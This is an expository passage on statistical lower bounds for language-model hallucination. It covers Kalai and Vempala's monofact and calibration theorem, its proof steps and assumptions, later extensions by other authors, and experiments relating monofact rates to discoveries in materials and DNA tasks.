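Nakkiran and colleagues found many post-trained models miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They also compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it. One went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The other went through direct preference optimisation as well, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. The model trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the rescaling argument, which depends on the cross-entropy loss.

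*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests. It measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. Formatting the questions as a chat brought the total increase in calibration error to 15.8%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes part of the worsened calibration to the conversational format, because tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

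However, cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration on every task. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can miscalibrate models, and attributes this to differences between the fine-tuning examples and the test questions. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the target answer to the alternatives during training, reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy. A fine-tuned model may well be calibrated on texts like its examples and overconfident elsewhere.

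Reinforcement learning need not destroy calibration either, if the reward accounts for it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) attributes poor calibration to the usual reward for correct answers, which penalises a confident error no more than a hesitant one. Its method adds a reward for agreement in meaning among correct answers and for variety among incorrect ones. Across three model families and four sets of open-ended questions, this lowered the average calibration error by up to 57% compared with the model before this training.

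## The 2023 lower bound and its proof

A calibrated base model assigns unseen factoids about the same total probability as facts missing from the corpus have in natural text. Kalai and Vempala proved that the model assigns nearly all of this probability to falsehoods if nothing in the corpus indicates which unseen factoids are true. They make this condition precise by describing how the facts, the corpus and the model are generated.

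### A world picked at random

The setup has a finite but very large set of factoids. A source of documents is drawn at random from a world distribution. The facts are the factoids that appear in the source's documents with positive probability, so the corpus has no errors. The source produces n independent documents, each with at most one factoid. A document without a factoid counts as containing an "empty" one, which is always true. A learning procedure turns the n documents into a language model, which generates text without a prompt or, equivalently, always from the same prompt.

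The random choice of world represents what the learner does not know. If only one world were possible, a procedure could ignore its corpus and output a correct list of birthdays written in by its programmer, and no theorem about all procedures could exclude this. With many possible worlds, a list written in advance is right only by luck, and the theorem can bound how accurate it is likely to be. In one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, the world distribution picks N factoids at random to be the facts, puts them in random order and gives them probabilities that follow a power law. A large corpus from such a world shows which facts are common but gives no information about which unseen factoids are true.

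Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that truth in this model means only that the source could state the factoid. If the source is Wikipedia, an accurate statement that never appears in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala adopt this definition for convenience and note that specifying the facts separately would not change the results.

Let O be the set of factoids that the corpus states, U the set of all other factoids, F the set of facts and H the set of falsehoods. Everything in O is true, so every falsehood is in U. As before, p(y) is the probability that a natural document states factoid y, and g(y) is the probability that a generated document does. The missing mass is p(U), and the hallucination rate is g(H).

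The simplest version of the theorem makes two further assumptions, both idealisations. Sparsity requires at least e^s falsehoods for every fact, which is about a million when s is 13.8. Regularity requires that, whatever the corpus contains, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing in natural text.

### The bound in numbers

Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 1 applies to any learning procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ,

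g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

where MF is the monofact rate and Mis the miscalibration. Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, which has nothing to do with the calibration measure δ in the 2025 bound.

Suppose that half of the documents in a corpus of 100 million contain a fact found in no other document, that there are a million falsehoods per fact, and that the model's miscalibration is 0.02. At 99% confidence, the last two terms of the bound are 0.0003 and 0.0006. The bound is then 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.0006, or about 0.48, so at least about 48% of the documents the model generates contain a falsehood.

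The monofact rate is a fraction of all documents, including those that state no factoid. If only a tenth of the documents contain factoids of the relevant kind, the rate cannot exceed 0.1, even if each of those factoids appears only once.

The introduction to Kalai and Vempala's paper gives a rounded version of the formula for 99% confidence, with 300 in place of 3/δ and 7/√n as the last term. These figures agree with the corollary, but the same passage then refers to a constant of 60, which is not in the formula. The correct value of 3/δ would be 60 at 95% confidence.

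Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, call the last two terms negligible for realistic amounts of data. This is true of the final term, which shrinks as the corpus grows, but the other term, 3e^(−s)/δ, does not depend on corpus size and is large when there are few falsehoods per fact.

| Falsehoods per fact | 3e^(−s)/δ at 99% confidence | At 95% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
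| 364 (a person's birthday) | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| 1 million | 0.0003 | 0.00006 | 0.000006 |

For birthdays with a monofact rate of 20%, the corollary gives no useful bound at 99% confidence, because 0.2 − 0.82 is below zero. It works much better for statements about who ate what, where and when, because there are far more ways for them to be false. The weakness with birthdays comes from one step near the end of the proof.

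### From the missing mass to the hallucination rate

The proof reverses the order in which the world and the corpus are drawn. The corpus comes first, and the world is then drawn from all those that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability given the corpus. This gives the same joint probabilities for worlds and corpora as drawing the world first and then the corpus. But now the model is fixed before the draw that determines which unseen factoids are true. (If training involves random choices, those can be fixed in advance too.) The model's probabilities therefore cannot depend on which unseen factoids are true, except through the information in the corpus.

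Let q be the coarsened version of p, in which each factoid has the average true probability of its bin. The proof goes from the missing mass p(U) to q(U), then to g(U), and finally to g(H), bounding the loss at each step.

The middle move is the easiest. Mis is the total variation distance between q and g, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of factoids. Applied to the set U, this gives

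g(U) ≥ q(U) − Mis.

The final move removes the unseen factoids that are true, since stating one of those is not a hallucination:

g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U).

Averaged over the possible worlds, g(F ∩ U) is the sum of g(y) × Pr[y is true] over all unseen factoids y. Because the g(y) add up to at most 1, this sum is at most the largest Pr[y is true]. Under regularity, every unseen factoid has the same probability of being true, which is the expected number of unseen facts divided by the number of unseen factoids. Sparsity limits this ratio to at most e^(−s). If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, a model can put on average at most a millionth of its probability on unseen truths, whichever unseen factoids it favours.

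In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) call this the pivotal step. They conclude from it that, if a discovery is a true statement missing from the corpus, the assumptions make discoveries practically impossible for any learning procedure. They therefore replace regularity with a "frontier" of candidates whose chance of being true, given the corpus, lies between two values α and β. Within the frontier, the expected ratio of true to false statements is then at most β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, a model makes on average one false claim for each discovery. The same step therefore leads to a much weaker conclusion when the corpus contains some evidence about what is missing.

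### What Lemma 2 adds

The remaining step is from p(U) to q(U). Coarsening preserves the total probability of each bin, so it can reduce the total probability of unseen factoids only in bins that also contain seen ones. Suppose a bin holds ten seen facts and 990 unseen factoids, and that in natural text the unseen ones have a total probability of 0.05 while the seen ones have almost none. Averaging gives each factoid a thousandth of the bin's total, so the ten seen facts get 1% of it and the unseen factoids lose only about 0.0005.

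If the bin instead held 990 seen facts and ten unseen factoids, and those ten had the 0.05 probability, averaging would move 99% of it onto the seen facts. The model could then be perfectly calibrated while giving hardly any probability to unseen factoids, and the bound would fail. But to create such a bin, the learner would have to identify which ten unseen factoids people actually mention. It cannot do this under regularity, where any ten unseen factoids have, on average, only ten of perhaps billions of equal shares of the missing mass.

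Lemma 2 turns this into an inequality. In each bin, the loss is at most the average true probability of the bin's unseen factoids multiplied by the number of its seen ones. The expected value of that average is no greater than the largest expected probability of any unseen factoid. Adding up the bins gives

E[(p(U) − q(U))₊] ≤ |O| × max E[p(y)],

where |O| is the number of different factoids in the corpus, the maximum is over unseen factoids, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The bins may depend on the model in any way, but not on which unseen factoids are true, because the averaging over worlds requires bins that stay the same from world to world. Kalai and Vempala's adaptive bins meet this condition, since they are based only on the model's own probabilities.

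### Theorem 1 and the last steps

Theorem 1 combines the three moves:

E[(p(U) − Mis − g(H))₊] ≤ max Pr[y is true] + |O| × max E[p(y)].

The left side is the average amount by which the hallucination rate falls short of the missing mass minus the miscalibration. The first term on the right accounts for lucky guesses among the unseen factoids, and the second is the loss from Lemma 2. The theorem does not assume sparsity or regularity, which are used only to make the right side small.

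Extending the four-factoid example provides a check on the inequality. Suppose the corpus mentions two facts with probability 0.4 each, and the missing 0.2 belongs to a single fact among 100 unseen candidates, all equally likely to be the true one. A calibrated model gives each candidate 0.002. It puts 0.002 on the truth and hallucinates at a rate of 0.198, so the shortfall is 0.002. Leaving aside the empty factoid, Theorem 1 allows an average shortfall of up to 0.01 + 2 × 0.002 = 0.014, well above 0.002, so the inequality holds.

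Under regularity and sparsity, each term on the right is at most e^(−s), so the average shortfall is at most 2e^(−s). Kalai and Vempala then use Markov's inequality to bound the shortfall in a single world. The inequality states that a nonnegative quantity has a probability of at most 1/c of reaching c times its average. Setting c = 3/(2δ) shows that the shortfall is below 3e^(−s)/δ with probability at least 1 − 2δ/3.

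This step makes the bound for birthdays too weak to be useful. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the formula limits the average shortfall to about 0.0055, but Markov's inequality at 99% confidence multiplies this by 150. The inequality uses only the average, so it has to allow for a model that puts all of its unseen probability on a few guesses that happen to be right. A model that spreads its guesses over many people would have a shortfall close to the average.

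The proof ends by replacing the unknown missing mass with the monofact rate. The Good–Turing results imply that p(U) is at least MF − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n), except with probability δ/3. The two failure probabilities add up to at most δ, which gives Corollary 1.

Only this last step assumes the documents are independent draws. If a corpus contains many copied pages, the monofact rate may be a poor estimate of the missing mass, but Theorem 1 still links the missing mass to the hallucination rate.

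### Weaker forms of regularity

Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that require less than perfect regularity. Suppose no unseen factoid is more than r times as likely to be true as the average unseen factoid, or has more than r times the average expected probability. Corollary 3 is the same as Corollary 1 except that r multiplies the sparsity term, which becomes 3re^(−s)/δ. With a million falsehoods per fact and 99% confidence, this term rises from 0.0003 to 0.003 when r is 10, and to 0.3 when r is 1,000.

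Corollary 2 drops the condition on expected probabilities and limits only the chance that an unseen claim is true. The proof must then allow for the possibility that a single unseen claim, if true, accounts for all of the missing mass. This adds a factor of n, the number of documents, to the sparsity term, which becomes 3rne^(−s)/δ. For a corpus of 100 million documents, a million falsehoods per fact and an r of 1, the term is 30,000, so the bound is useless. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take three trillion falsehoods per fact.

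A bound that gets worse as the corpus grows might suggest that enough data could eliminate hallucination in such worlds. Das and Srivastava show that it could not, as long as the model still generates unseen statements. They call g(U), the probability that the model states something missing from its corpus, the innovation rate. They prove, without the condition on expected probabilities, that with probability at least 1 − δ

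g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)),

where K is the largest number of facts in any possible world and |U| is the number of unseen factoids. With a million falsehoods per fact and 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the probability that the model gives to unseen factoids falls on falsehoods. A model that scatters this probability widely hits few truths because truths are rare, and a model that concentrates it on a single factoid has almost certainly picked a false one. Calibration plays no part in this result.

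The formula also gives a stronger bound than Corollary 1 for birthdays. A date for someone missing from the corpus has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and a new date for someone in the corpus is always wrong. So, with 99% confidence, at least 72% of the model's unseen birthday statements are false. If the model puts 20% of its probability on these statements, its hallucination rate is above 14%, whereas Corollary 1 gives no positive lower bound.

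Das and Srivastava return to calibration when they relate the innovation rate to the missing mass. Without the condition on expected probabilities, they can show only that coarsening leaves at least a fraction 1/(K + 1) of the missing mass on unseen factoids. If there are 100 million facts and the missing mass is 20%, this guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about two in a billion for a calibrated model. They describe the result as a qualitative recovery of the original conclusion under weaker assumptions. The result shows that the rate is above zero, but a rate this low would have no practical importance. The 2023 bound is substantial because it assumes the condition on expected probabilities.

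### Several types of fact

A single monofact rate for a whole corpus combines different types of fact, such as gossip and the capitals of countries. Corollary 4 gives a separate bound for each of k types, with its own monofact rate and miscalibration, and all k bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Kalai and Vempala prove this by dividing the permitted chance of failure equally among the types, which changes the last two terms to 3ke^(−s)/δ and √(6 ln(6k/δ)/n). With ten types and the earlier figures, these terms are 0.003 and 0.0007, so using separate bounds weakens the result very little.

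The monofact rate for each type is still a fraction of all documents. Suppose posts about meals make up 2% of the corpus and half of them state a fact that appears only once. Their monofact rate is 0.01, and the lower bound applies to the fraction of all generated documents that contain a false statement about a meal. If the model generates posts about meals as often as people write them, dividing by 2% gives a lower bound of about half for the model's statements about meals.

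This formula gives no useful bound for a very rare type of fact. If the type appears in one document in 10,000, its monofact rate is at most 0.0001, which is less than the sampling error of 0.0007. One could apply Corollary 1 to the 10,000 documents of that type alone, where the monofact rate might be 0.5 and the sampling error 0.06, but this would require the model to be well calibrated among statements of that type.

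### Why the bound cannot be much higher

Kalai and Vempala construct a learning procedure that is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. So no proof can show that calibrated models must hallucinate at twice that rate.

The procedure memorises every fact in the corpus and computes the monofact rate, MF. It then spreads a probability of MF evenly over all unseen factoids and the remaining 1 − MF evenly over the seen ones. In the ten-document example, the monofact rate is 40%, so the model gives each of the six seen facts a probability of 10% and shares the other 40% among the unseen factoids. The model imitates the source poorly, because it makes fact A, which appeared four times, only as likely as F, which appeared once.

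That doesn't add to the model's miscalibration, which depends only on group totals. The model has two groups, seen and unseen, so its miscalibration is the gap between the missing mass and the monofact rate. For 100 million documents, the Good–Turing results limit this gap to 0.0007 at 99% confidence. The hallucination rate cannot exceed the monofact rate, since all falsehoods are among the unseen factoids.

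With a monofact rate of 0.5 and a million falsehoods per fact, a model with this miscalibration must hallucinate at least 49.8% of the time under Corollary 1, close to the procedure's upper limit of 50%. The upper limit holds for any world distribution, without assuming that its facts are sparse or regular.

The lower bound is also nearly tight when the procedure is miscalibrated. If the procedure gives unseen factoids a total probability of MF − 0.1 instead of MF, its hallucination rate falls by about 0.1 and its miscalibration rises by about 0.1. So no general theorem could establish a higher minimum hallucination rate at any level of miscalibration between zero and the monofact rate, apart from the small correction terms.

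Real models need not hallucinate at a rate close to MF − Mis. Kalai and Vempala describe their procedure as neither efficient nor a good language model, and a real model may also make errors about facts that its corpus states many times. Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equality with fitted coefficients for the monofact rate and miscalibration, but found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. A higher lower bound would need assumptions beyond calibration, such as a limit on how much the model can memorise.

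### Any architecture, any order of words

The corollaries hold for every learning procedure because the proof assumes only that the procedure gets all its information about the world from the corpus. They therefore apply to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and also to procedures that no computer could run. Adding parameters or computing power cannot supply evidence that the corpus lacks. Kalai and Vempala write that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy.

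Architecture can still affect the bound through Mis, the model's miscalibration over factoids. The gibberish that a trigram model generates counts as stating the empty factoid. If half of natural documents state a real factoid and almost none of the generated ones do, Mis is close to 0.5, and the bound permits a very low rate of hallucination. The bound is more restrictive for a modern architecture, which imitates natural text well enough to keep Mis small.

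The bound also holds for models that predict one token at a time, because the proof uses only the probabilities of whole documents, grouped by the factoid they state. Kalai and Vempala accept that a transformer's limited computation may lead it to begin a sentence that it cannot complete truthfully. This would be a cause of error in addition to the statistical one.

If a model can use a search engine, or if people tell it during training which of its statements were false, its output no longer depends on the corpus alone. Das and Srivastava suggest treating retrieved documents as an extension of the corpus. The missing mass is then what neither the corpus nor the retrieved documents cover, and the system can still hallucinate about it. They also note that feedback on the truth of its outputs may let a model make fewer false statements while still generating new statements.

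## Arbitrary facts, systematic facts and the assumptions of the bound

The 2023 bound concerns only facts that a learner cannot work out from its corpus. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts, such as who ate what, when, where and why, with systematic facts, such as the inequality 572 < 120523. If a corpus contains neither that inequality nor a post about Alexa Wilkins's tuna sandwich, a learner that has picked up the rule for comparing numbers can still tell that the inequality is true, but it cannot know what Wilkins had for lunch. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model should make errors about systematic facts, and they note that people often class such errors as faulty reasoning or arithmetic rather than hallucination.

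The monofact rate can be badly misleading for systematic facts. Suppose a source produces random true inequalities between whole numbers up to a million. There are about 500 billion of them, so almost every inequality in a corpus of a million appears exactly once. The monofact rate and the missing mass are both close to 100%. Yet a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can spread its probability evenly over all true inequalities, which makes it perfectly calibrated and free of errors.

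### Where a learnable rule breaks the proof

The proof fails for inequalities at the step that limits how much probability a model can put on unseen truths. The limit is the largest chance that any unseen factoid has of being true. That chance is tiny for lunches, but it is 1 for inequalities because the rule determines which ones are true. The step then shows only that the model puts at most 100% of its probability on unseen truths, which holds for any model.

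The other term in Theorem 1, the loss from Lemma 2, stays small, at about a million divided by 500 billion. The proof fails only because the learner can identify which unseen statements are true.

An unseen statement's chance of being true depends on the corpus, so the same fact can be arbitrary given one corpus and systematic given another. That a train leaves at 14:37 is arbitrary for a learner that has seen two or three departures, but systematic for one that has seen enough to infer a half-hourly timetable. Perhaps nobody has ever written down the inequality 17 < 124398 or a particular invented book title, but people know that it is acceptable to make up the inequality and not the title. Kalai and Vempala think it conceivable that language models could also represent this distinction, and suggest that teaching models to recognise it could help to reduce hallucination.

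### One fact per document, no errors and a fixed world

Several of the assumptions describe conditions more favourable than real ones. If a model must hallucinate even under those conditions, one would expect it to hallucinate in practice too. This reasoning is sound for some of the assumptions and doubtful for others.

Limiting each document to one factoid lets p and g be probability distributions over factoids. Kalai and Vempala write that they could extend the model to documents with several factoids, but that this would require more notation. Having several factoids per document could raise or lower the hallucination rate. If documents each make ten independent statements, and each statement has a 20% chance of being false, 89% of the documents contain a falsehood, although the share of false statements is still 20%. But the facts in one document can be evidence about each other, as when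 a profile lists somebody's school, home town and year of graduation. Kalai and Vempala concede that several facts per document might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their bounds would not apply.

Assuming an error-free corpus is a safer simplification. The proof requires only that unseen, untrue factoids count as falsehoods, and they still do if the corpus contains errors. Any false statements the model learns from the corpus add to the hallucinations already counted in the bound, so dropping this assumption can only raise the hallucination rate.

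The bound also assumes independent draws from a world that never changes. Real text contains duplicates and changes over time, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge. Duplicates only distort the monofact rate as an estimate of the missing mass, but change over time is a more serious problem. Some facts in the corpus become false, such as a shop's opening hours, and new facts arise that no earlier corpus could have contained. Both make a language model less accurate about the present, and they also mean that the monofact rate no longer estimates what the model is missing today. A changing world therefore probably causes more hallucination than the formula gives, but no theorem quantifies the difference.

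Finally, the bound assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. Prompts can raise the hallucination rate almost without limit. Kalai and Vempala give the example of "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", which has no true completion. Prompts can also lower the rate to zero if they contain all the facts and the model has nothing to add. Similarly, there is no statistical reason for errors when a model summarises a text in its prompt, because it could check every claim against that text.

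Das and Srivastava expect the conclusions to remain at least as strong with prompts and with errors in the corpus. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious, and the evidence supports their caution because some departures from the ideal setting, such as prompts that supply the facts, lower the minimum hallucination rate.

### Sparsity and the choice of factoids

The sparsity assumption makes lucky guesses rare, so relaxing it lowers the bound. If each unseen claim were about a coin toss and had only one false alternative, a model that guessed would be right half the time, and only half of the probability it gave to unseen claims would fall on falsehoods. Claims with more details are far harder to guess. Kalai and Vempala write the ratio of falsehoods to facts as an exponential, e^s, because each further detail about a lunch, such as the place or the reason for choosing it, multiplies the number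 of ways the claim can be false.

Anyone who applies the theorem must choose the set of factoids. Kalai and Vempala advise leaving out minor variants, such as a reference that differs from a real one only by an author's middle name, because it is unclear whether these are hallucinations.

Adding absurd factoids, such as claims that people lunched on gravel, increases the number of falsehoods per fact but does not strengthen the bound. The absurd claims lower the average chance that an unseen factoid is true, so the plausible ones are further above the average. The regularity parameter r measures this gap, and it rises in the same proportion as the number of falsehoods. The correction term in Corollary 3 is 3re^(−s)/δ, so the rise in r cancels the fall in e^(−s).

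### Regularity and the meals example

Kalai and Vempala call regularity their most important assumption. Its strict form requires all unseen factoids to be equally likely to be true, while the relaxed form allows the most likely one to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one.

Their example of a world that needs the relaxed form has fixed sets of people, dates, foods and places. On each date, each person eats one random food in one random place, and the source mentions all these meals equally often. If the corpus includes a report of Wilkins's tuna sandwich on Tuesday, it rules out every other food and place for that meal. Strict regularity fails because those alternatives are unseen factoids with no chance of being true, while factoids about unmentioned meals could still be true.

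How far it fails depends on how many meals the corpus covers. With 1,000 foods and 1,000 places, each meal has a million possibilities. If the corpus covers 80% of the meals, about 80% of the unseen factoids are impossible, and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The average chance is one in five million, so r is 5. In general, r is roughly 1 divided by the share of meals missing from the corpus. It is largest when only one meal is missing, when it equals the number of people times the number of dates, the limit Kalai and Vempala give.

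For a million people and 365 dates, that limit is 365 million, which would make Corollary 3 useless. But in this world the source mentions all meals equally often, so the share of missing meals equals the missing mass. r is therefore very large only when almost no meals are missing and there is little hallucination to bound. With a missing mass of 20%, r is 5 and the correction term is 0.0015 at 99% confidence. This smaller value can be used because, as Kalai and Vempala note, regularity need only hold for most corpora, not every one.

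People with predictable lunches are a more serious problem. Suppose the corpus records somebody having the same lunch in the same place on 50 different days, which makes that lunch 90% likely on an unrecorded day. The average unseen factoid has a probability of at most about one in a million, so r is at least 900,000 and the correction term is at least 270. Kalai and Vempala leave such people out of the set of factoids. They also accept that a model might actually hallucinate less if there were many such people, because it could learn their habits.

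One person with predictable lunches is enough to make r this large, even though those lunches barely affect the overall rate of hallucination, because r depends on how likely the most likely unseen factoid is and not on how often people mention it. A large r therefore means that the theorem gives no useful bound, but it doesn't show that a model can avoid hallucination.

In their 2025 model of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues make the simpler assumption that the correct answers to different prompts are random and independent of each other. If each prompt is about one person's lunch on one date, a known meal rules out only other answers to the same prompt, so the complication in the meals example disappears. People who eat predictably still violate the assumption, because their lunches on different days are not independent.

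### Facts that are partly predictable

Many real facts fall between the arbitrary, such as a stranger's lunch, and the systematic, such as an inequality. Kalai and Vempala concede that regularity may not hold for facts with "a mild systematic component". In their example, the post about the tuna sandwich also implies that Wilkins has eaten at that restaurant at some point, which is a separate but overlapping fact.

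A birth year is partly predictable from a career, since somebody who finished a first degree in 2004 was probably born around 1982. Suppose a corpus lacks some people's birth years but describes their careers, which narrow each birth year to seven candidates with probabilities of 30%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%. A calibrated model that generates the years in these proportions is right about 20% of the time, the sum of the squared probabilities. If the missing birth years account for 20% of all mentions, the model hallucinates about 16% of the time. If those birth years were unpredictable, the rate would be close to 20%.

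Theorem 1 gives no bound in this case because it allows for lucky guesses by subtracting the largest chance, 0.3, from a missing mass of only 0.2. The approach of Das and Srivastava works better because it compares the lucky guesses with the probability that the model gives to unseen statements, rather than with all of its probability. They extend their result to r-regular facts in an appendix. By the same calculation, if no unseen statement has more than a 30% chance of being true, at least 70% of the model's unseen probability falls on falsehoods on average. A model that puts 20% on unseen statements would then have an average hallucination rate of at least 14%, so mild predictability reduces the forced errors roughly in proportion but does not eliminate them.

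The level of detail also matters. The day and month of birth remain arbitrary even if the year is easy to guess. The best guess at a full date of birth would have a 30% chance of getting the year right and a 1 in 365 chance of getting the day right, or less than 0.1% overall. A model that learns to estimate people's ages will still get almost all dates of birth missing from its training data wrong.

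*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) models a mixture of the two kinds of fact. Each training example receives its label from a fixed rule with probability 1 − ε and an arbitrary label with probability ε. A network that has learned the rule can label a new example correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. It has to memorise the exceptions one by one, which requires enough parameters, and it cannot predict new ones. The setting involves labels instead of generated text, but as with the birth years, errors are unavoidable only on the part of the data that the rule does not determine.

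### A frontier between the known and the arbitrary

Uzunoglu and colleagues apply the theory to scientific discoveries, which they regard as neither arbitrary nor systematic. Scientists often start from a plausible guess that the existing evidence supports but doesn't confirm. They represent such guesses as a frontier, the set of candidates whose chance of being true lies between α and β. The remaining unseen statements form an arbitrary region, where the original assumptions still hold.

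From this they derive an exchange rate between discoveries and hallucinations. Let γ be the average chance of being true among the frontier statements that the model generates, weighted by how often it generates each. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods within the frontier is then

γ/(1 − γ).

A γ of 1/2 gives one false claim per discovery, a γ of 0.1 gives nine, and a γ of 0.9 gives one for every nine discoveries. Because γ is at least α, the ratio of discoveries to false claims has a lower limit of α/(1 − α) as well as the upper limit of β/(1 − β). A model can improve its ratio by keeping to safe candidates, which Uzunoglu and colleagues compare to incremental science, but it cannot exceed the upper limit without further evidence. The result follows from averaging, does not depend on calibration, and would hold equally for guesses at birth years.

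Calibration matters when they relate discoveries to the monofact rate. Write D for the expected probability that the model states a discovery, and ρ for the share of its unseen probability that falls in the arbitrary region, which they call frontier leakage. MF, Mis, s and n have the same meaning as in the 2023 bound. Each of the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

D ≤ β × (MF + Mis + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n))

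D ≥ α(1 − ρ) × (MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)).

The second bracket is the 2023 lower bound on hallucination. Here it gives the minimum probability that the model assigns to unseen statements of any kind, and the factors in front convert this into a minimum for discoveries. With a monofact rate of 0.5, a miscalibration of 0.02, an α of 0.2, a β of 0.6, a leakage of 0.3, a large corpus and many falsehoods per fact, the model states a discovery in 7% to 31% of its outputs. If the leakage is 1, the minimum drops to zero, as in the original theory.

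Both bounds also require that no calibration bin contain both a frontier candidate and an observed statement. This condition is demanding because a calibrated model may well give a promising candidate about the same probability as a rare fact from its corpus, which would put the two in the same bin. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so for a real field of science the bounds give a direction but no usable numbers.

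### Experiments on materials and DNA

To test whether a higher monofact rate leads to more discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues further trained two models with public weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, the model receives a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and must name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. In the DNA task, the model receives a 200-base DNA sequence and the desired changes in its regulatory activity in three cell types, and must name the single edit that produces them.

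They built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The models trained in two stages, first learning to give direct answers from 10,000 examples in the materials task or 20,000 in the DNA task, then learning from 4,000 examples with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. They saw each example once per stage. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded formula or edit, either in a single attempt or in one of 16.

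Discoveries rose with the monofact rate in both tasks, for both models and after both stages. After the second stage, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test materials within 16 attempts at a monofact rate of 0, 22.5% at a rate of 0.5 and 27.8% at a rate of 1, so most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. Letting the model reason for longer led to more discoveries at every monofact rate without changing the trend. Removing the crystal structure lowered the results to between 13.9% and 20.6%, but the gain from the lowest to the highest rate was almost the same.

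The evidence in the prompt had a much larger effect than the monofact rate. gpt-oss-20b found 56.4% of the materials when the prompt included half of a reasoning trace that Claude had written with access to the answer, and 97.3% when it included the whole trace. In the theory's terms, such hints move a candidate from the frontier towards the statements that the evidence settles.

A higher monofact rate usually also means a more varied training set, which could explain the gain on its own. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore trained gpt-oss-20b on sets of 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 chemical systems (the set of elements in a material). Discoveries still increased as the monofact rate went from 0 to 0.4. This rules out the number of different systems as the cause, but the sets also differed in how evenly the examples were spread across systems. At a rate of 0, every system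 had two examples. At 0.4, 4,000 systems had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. The gain might come from the systems with a single example, as the theory predicts, or from the more uneven distribution.

When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage materials data for one epoch, or one pass over the data, discoveries rose with the monofact rate. After three or five epochs, they stayed roughly flat. The extra epochs increased discoveries at low monofact rates and reduced them at high ones. Calibration error on the test set rose with the monofact rate after three and five epochs but stayed flat after one. This agrees with the lower bound, in which miscalibration offsets monofacts. The evidence is limited, because this calibration error compares the model's confidence in a formula with its accuracy and is not the theorem's Mis. Repetition also encourages memorisation, which could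 reduce discoveries by itself.

There are larger gaps between the theorem and the test in what counts as a monofact. The theorem is about repeated mentions of the same statement, but Uzunoglu and colleagues count monofacts by chemical system, so water and hydrogen peroxide are not separate facts because both belong to the system H–O. In the DNA task, a sequence is a monofact if no other training example overlaps with it on more than 150 bases. A monofact rate of 0 therefore means that every example has a related example in the training set, even though each formula might appear only once.

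They also set the monofact rate by choosing the examples, whereas the Good–Turing estimate requires a random sample from the source. Any 10,000 distinct formulas leave out the same number of formulas, whichever chemical systems they belong to, so the chosen rate is a poor estimate of the missing mass. If it were the theorem's MF, raising it from 0 to 1 would raise the upper limit on discoveries from little more than the error terms to about β, but the measured share rose by less than a third.

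The prompts are a further difference, because the bounds describe a model that generates statements freely. On the 2025 test materials, 98% to 99% of what gpt-oss-20b generated was absent from its training data at every monofact rate. In the theory, more monofacts lead to discoveries by making unseen statements more probable, but here that probability could hardly increase. Instead, a larger share of the unseen statements was correct, so hallucinations fell as discoveries rose. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two snapshots. In a sample of 1,000 test materials, 72.3% belonged to chemical systems that were absent from training. In a smaller experiment that matches the theorem more closely, on held-out materials from the 2024 snapshot, the model did generate more unseen statements as the monofact rate increased, and both discoveries and hallucinations became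 more frequent.

Mixing the two fields produced a result that the missing mass doesn't explain. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on a mix of materials data with a monofact rate of 1 and DNA data whose monofact rate they varied. The model generally found more materials when the DNA data had more monofacts, though not steadily. When trained on DNA data alone, it found far fewer materials and showed no such trend. Rare DNA sequences contain no information about how many materials are missing from a database, so part of the benefit of monofacts may come from something else, such as less memorisation during training.

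## Reducing generation errors to a yes-or-no classification problem

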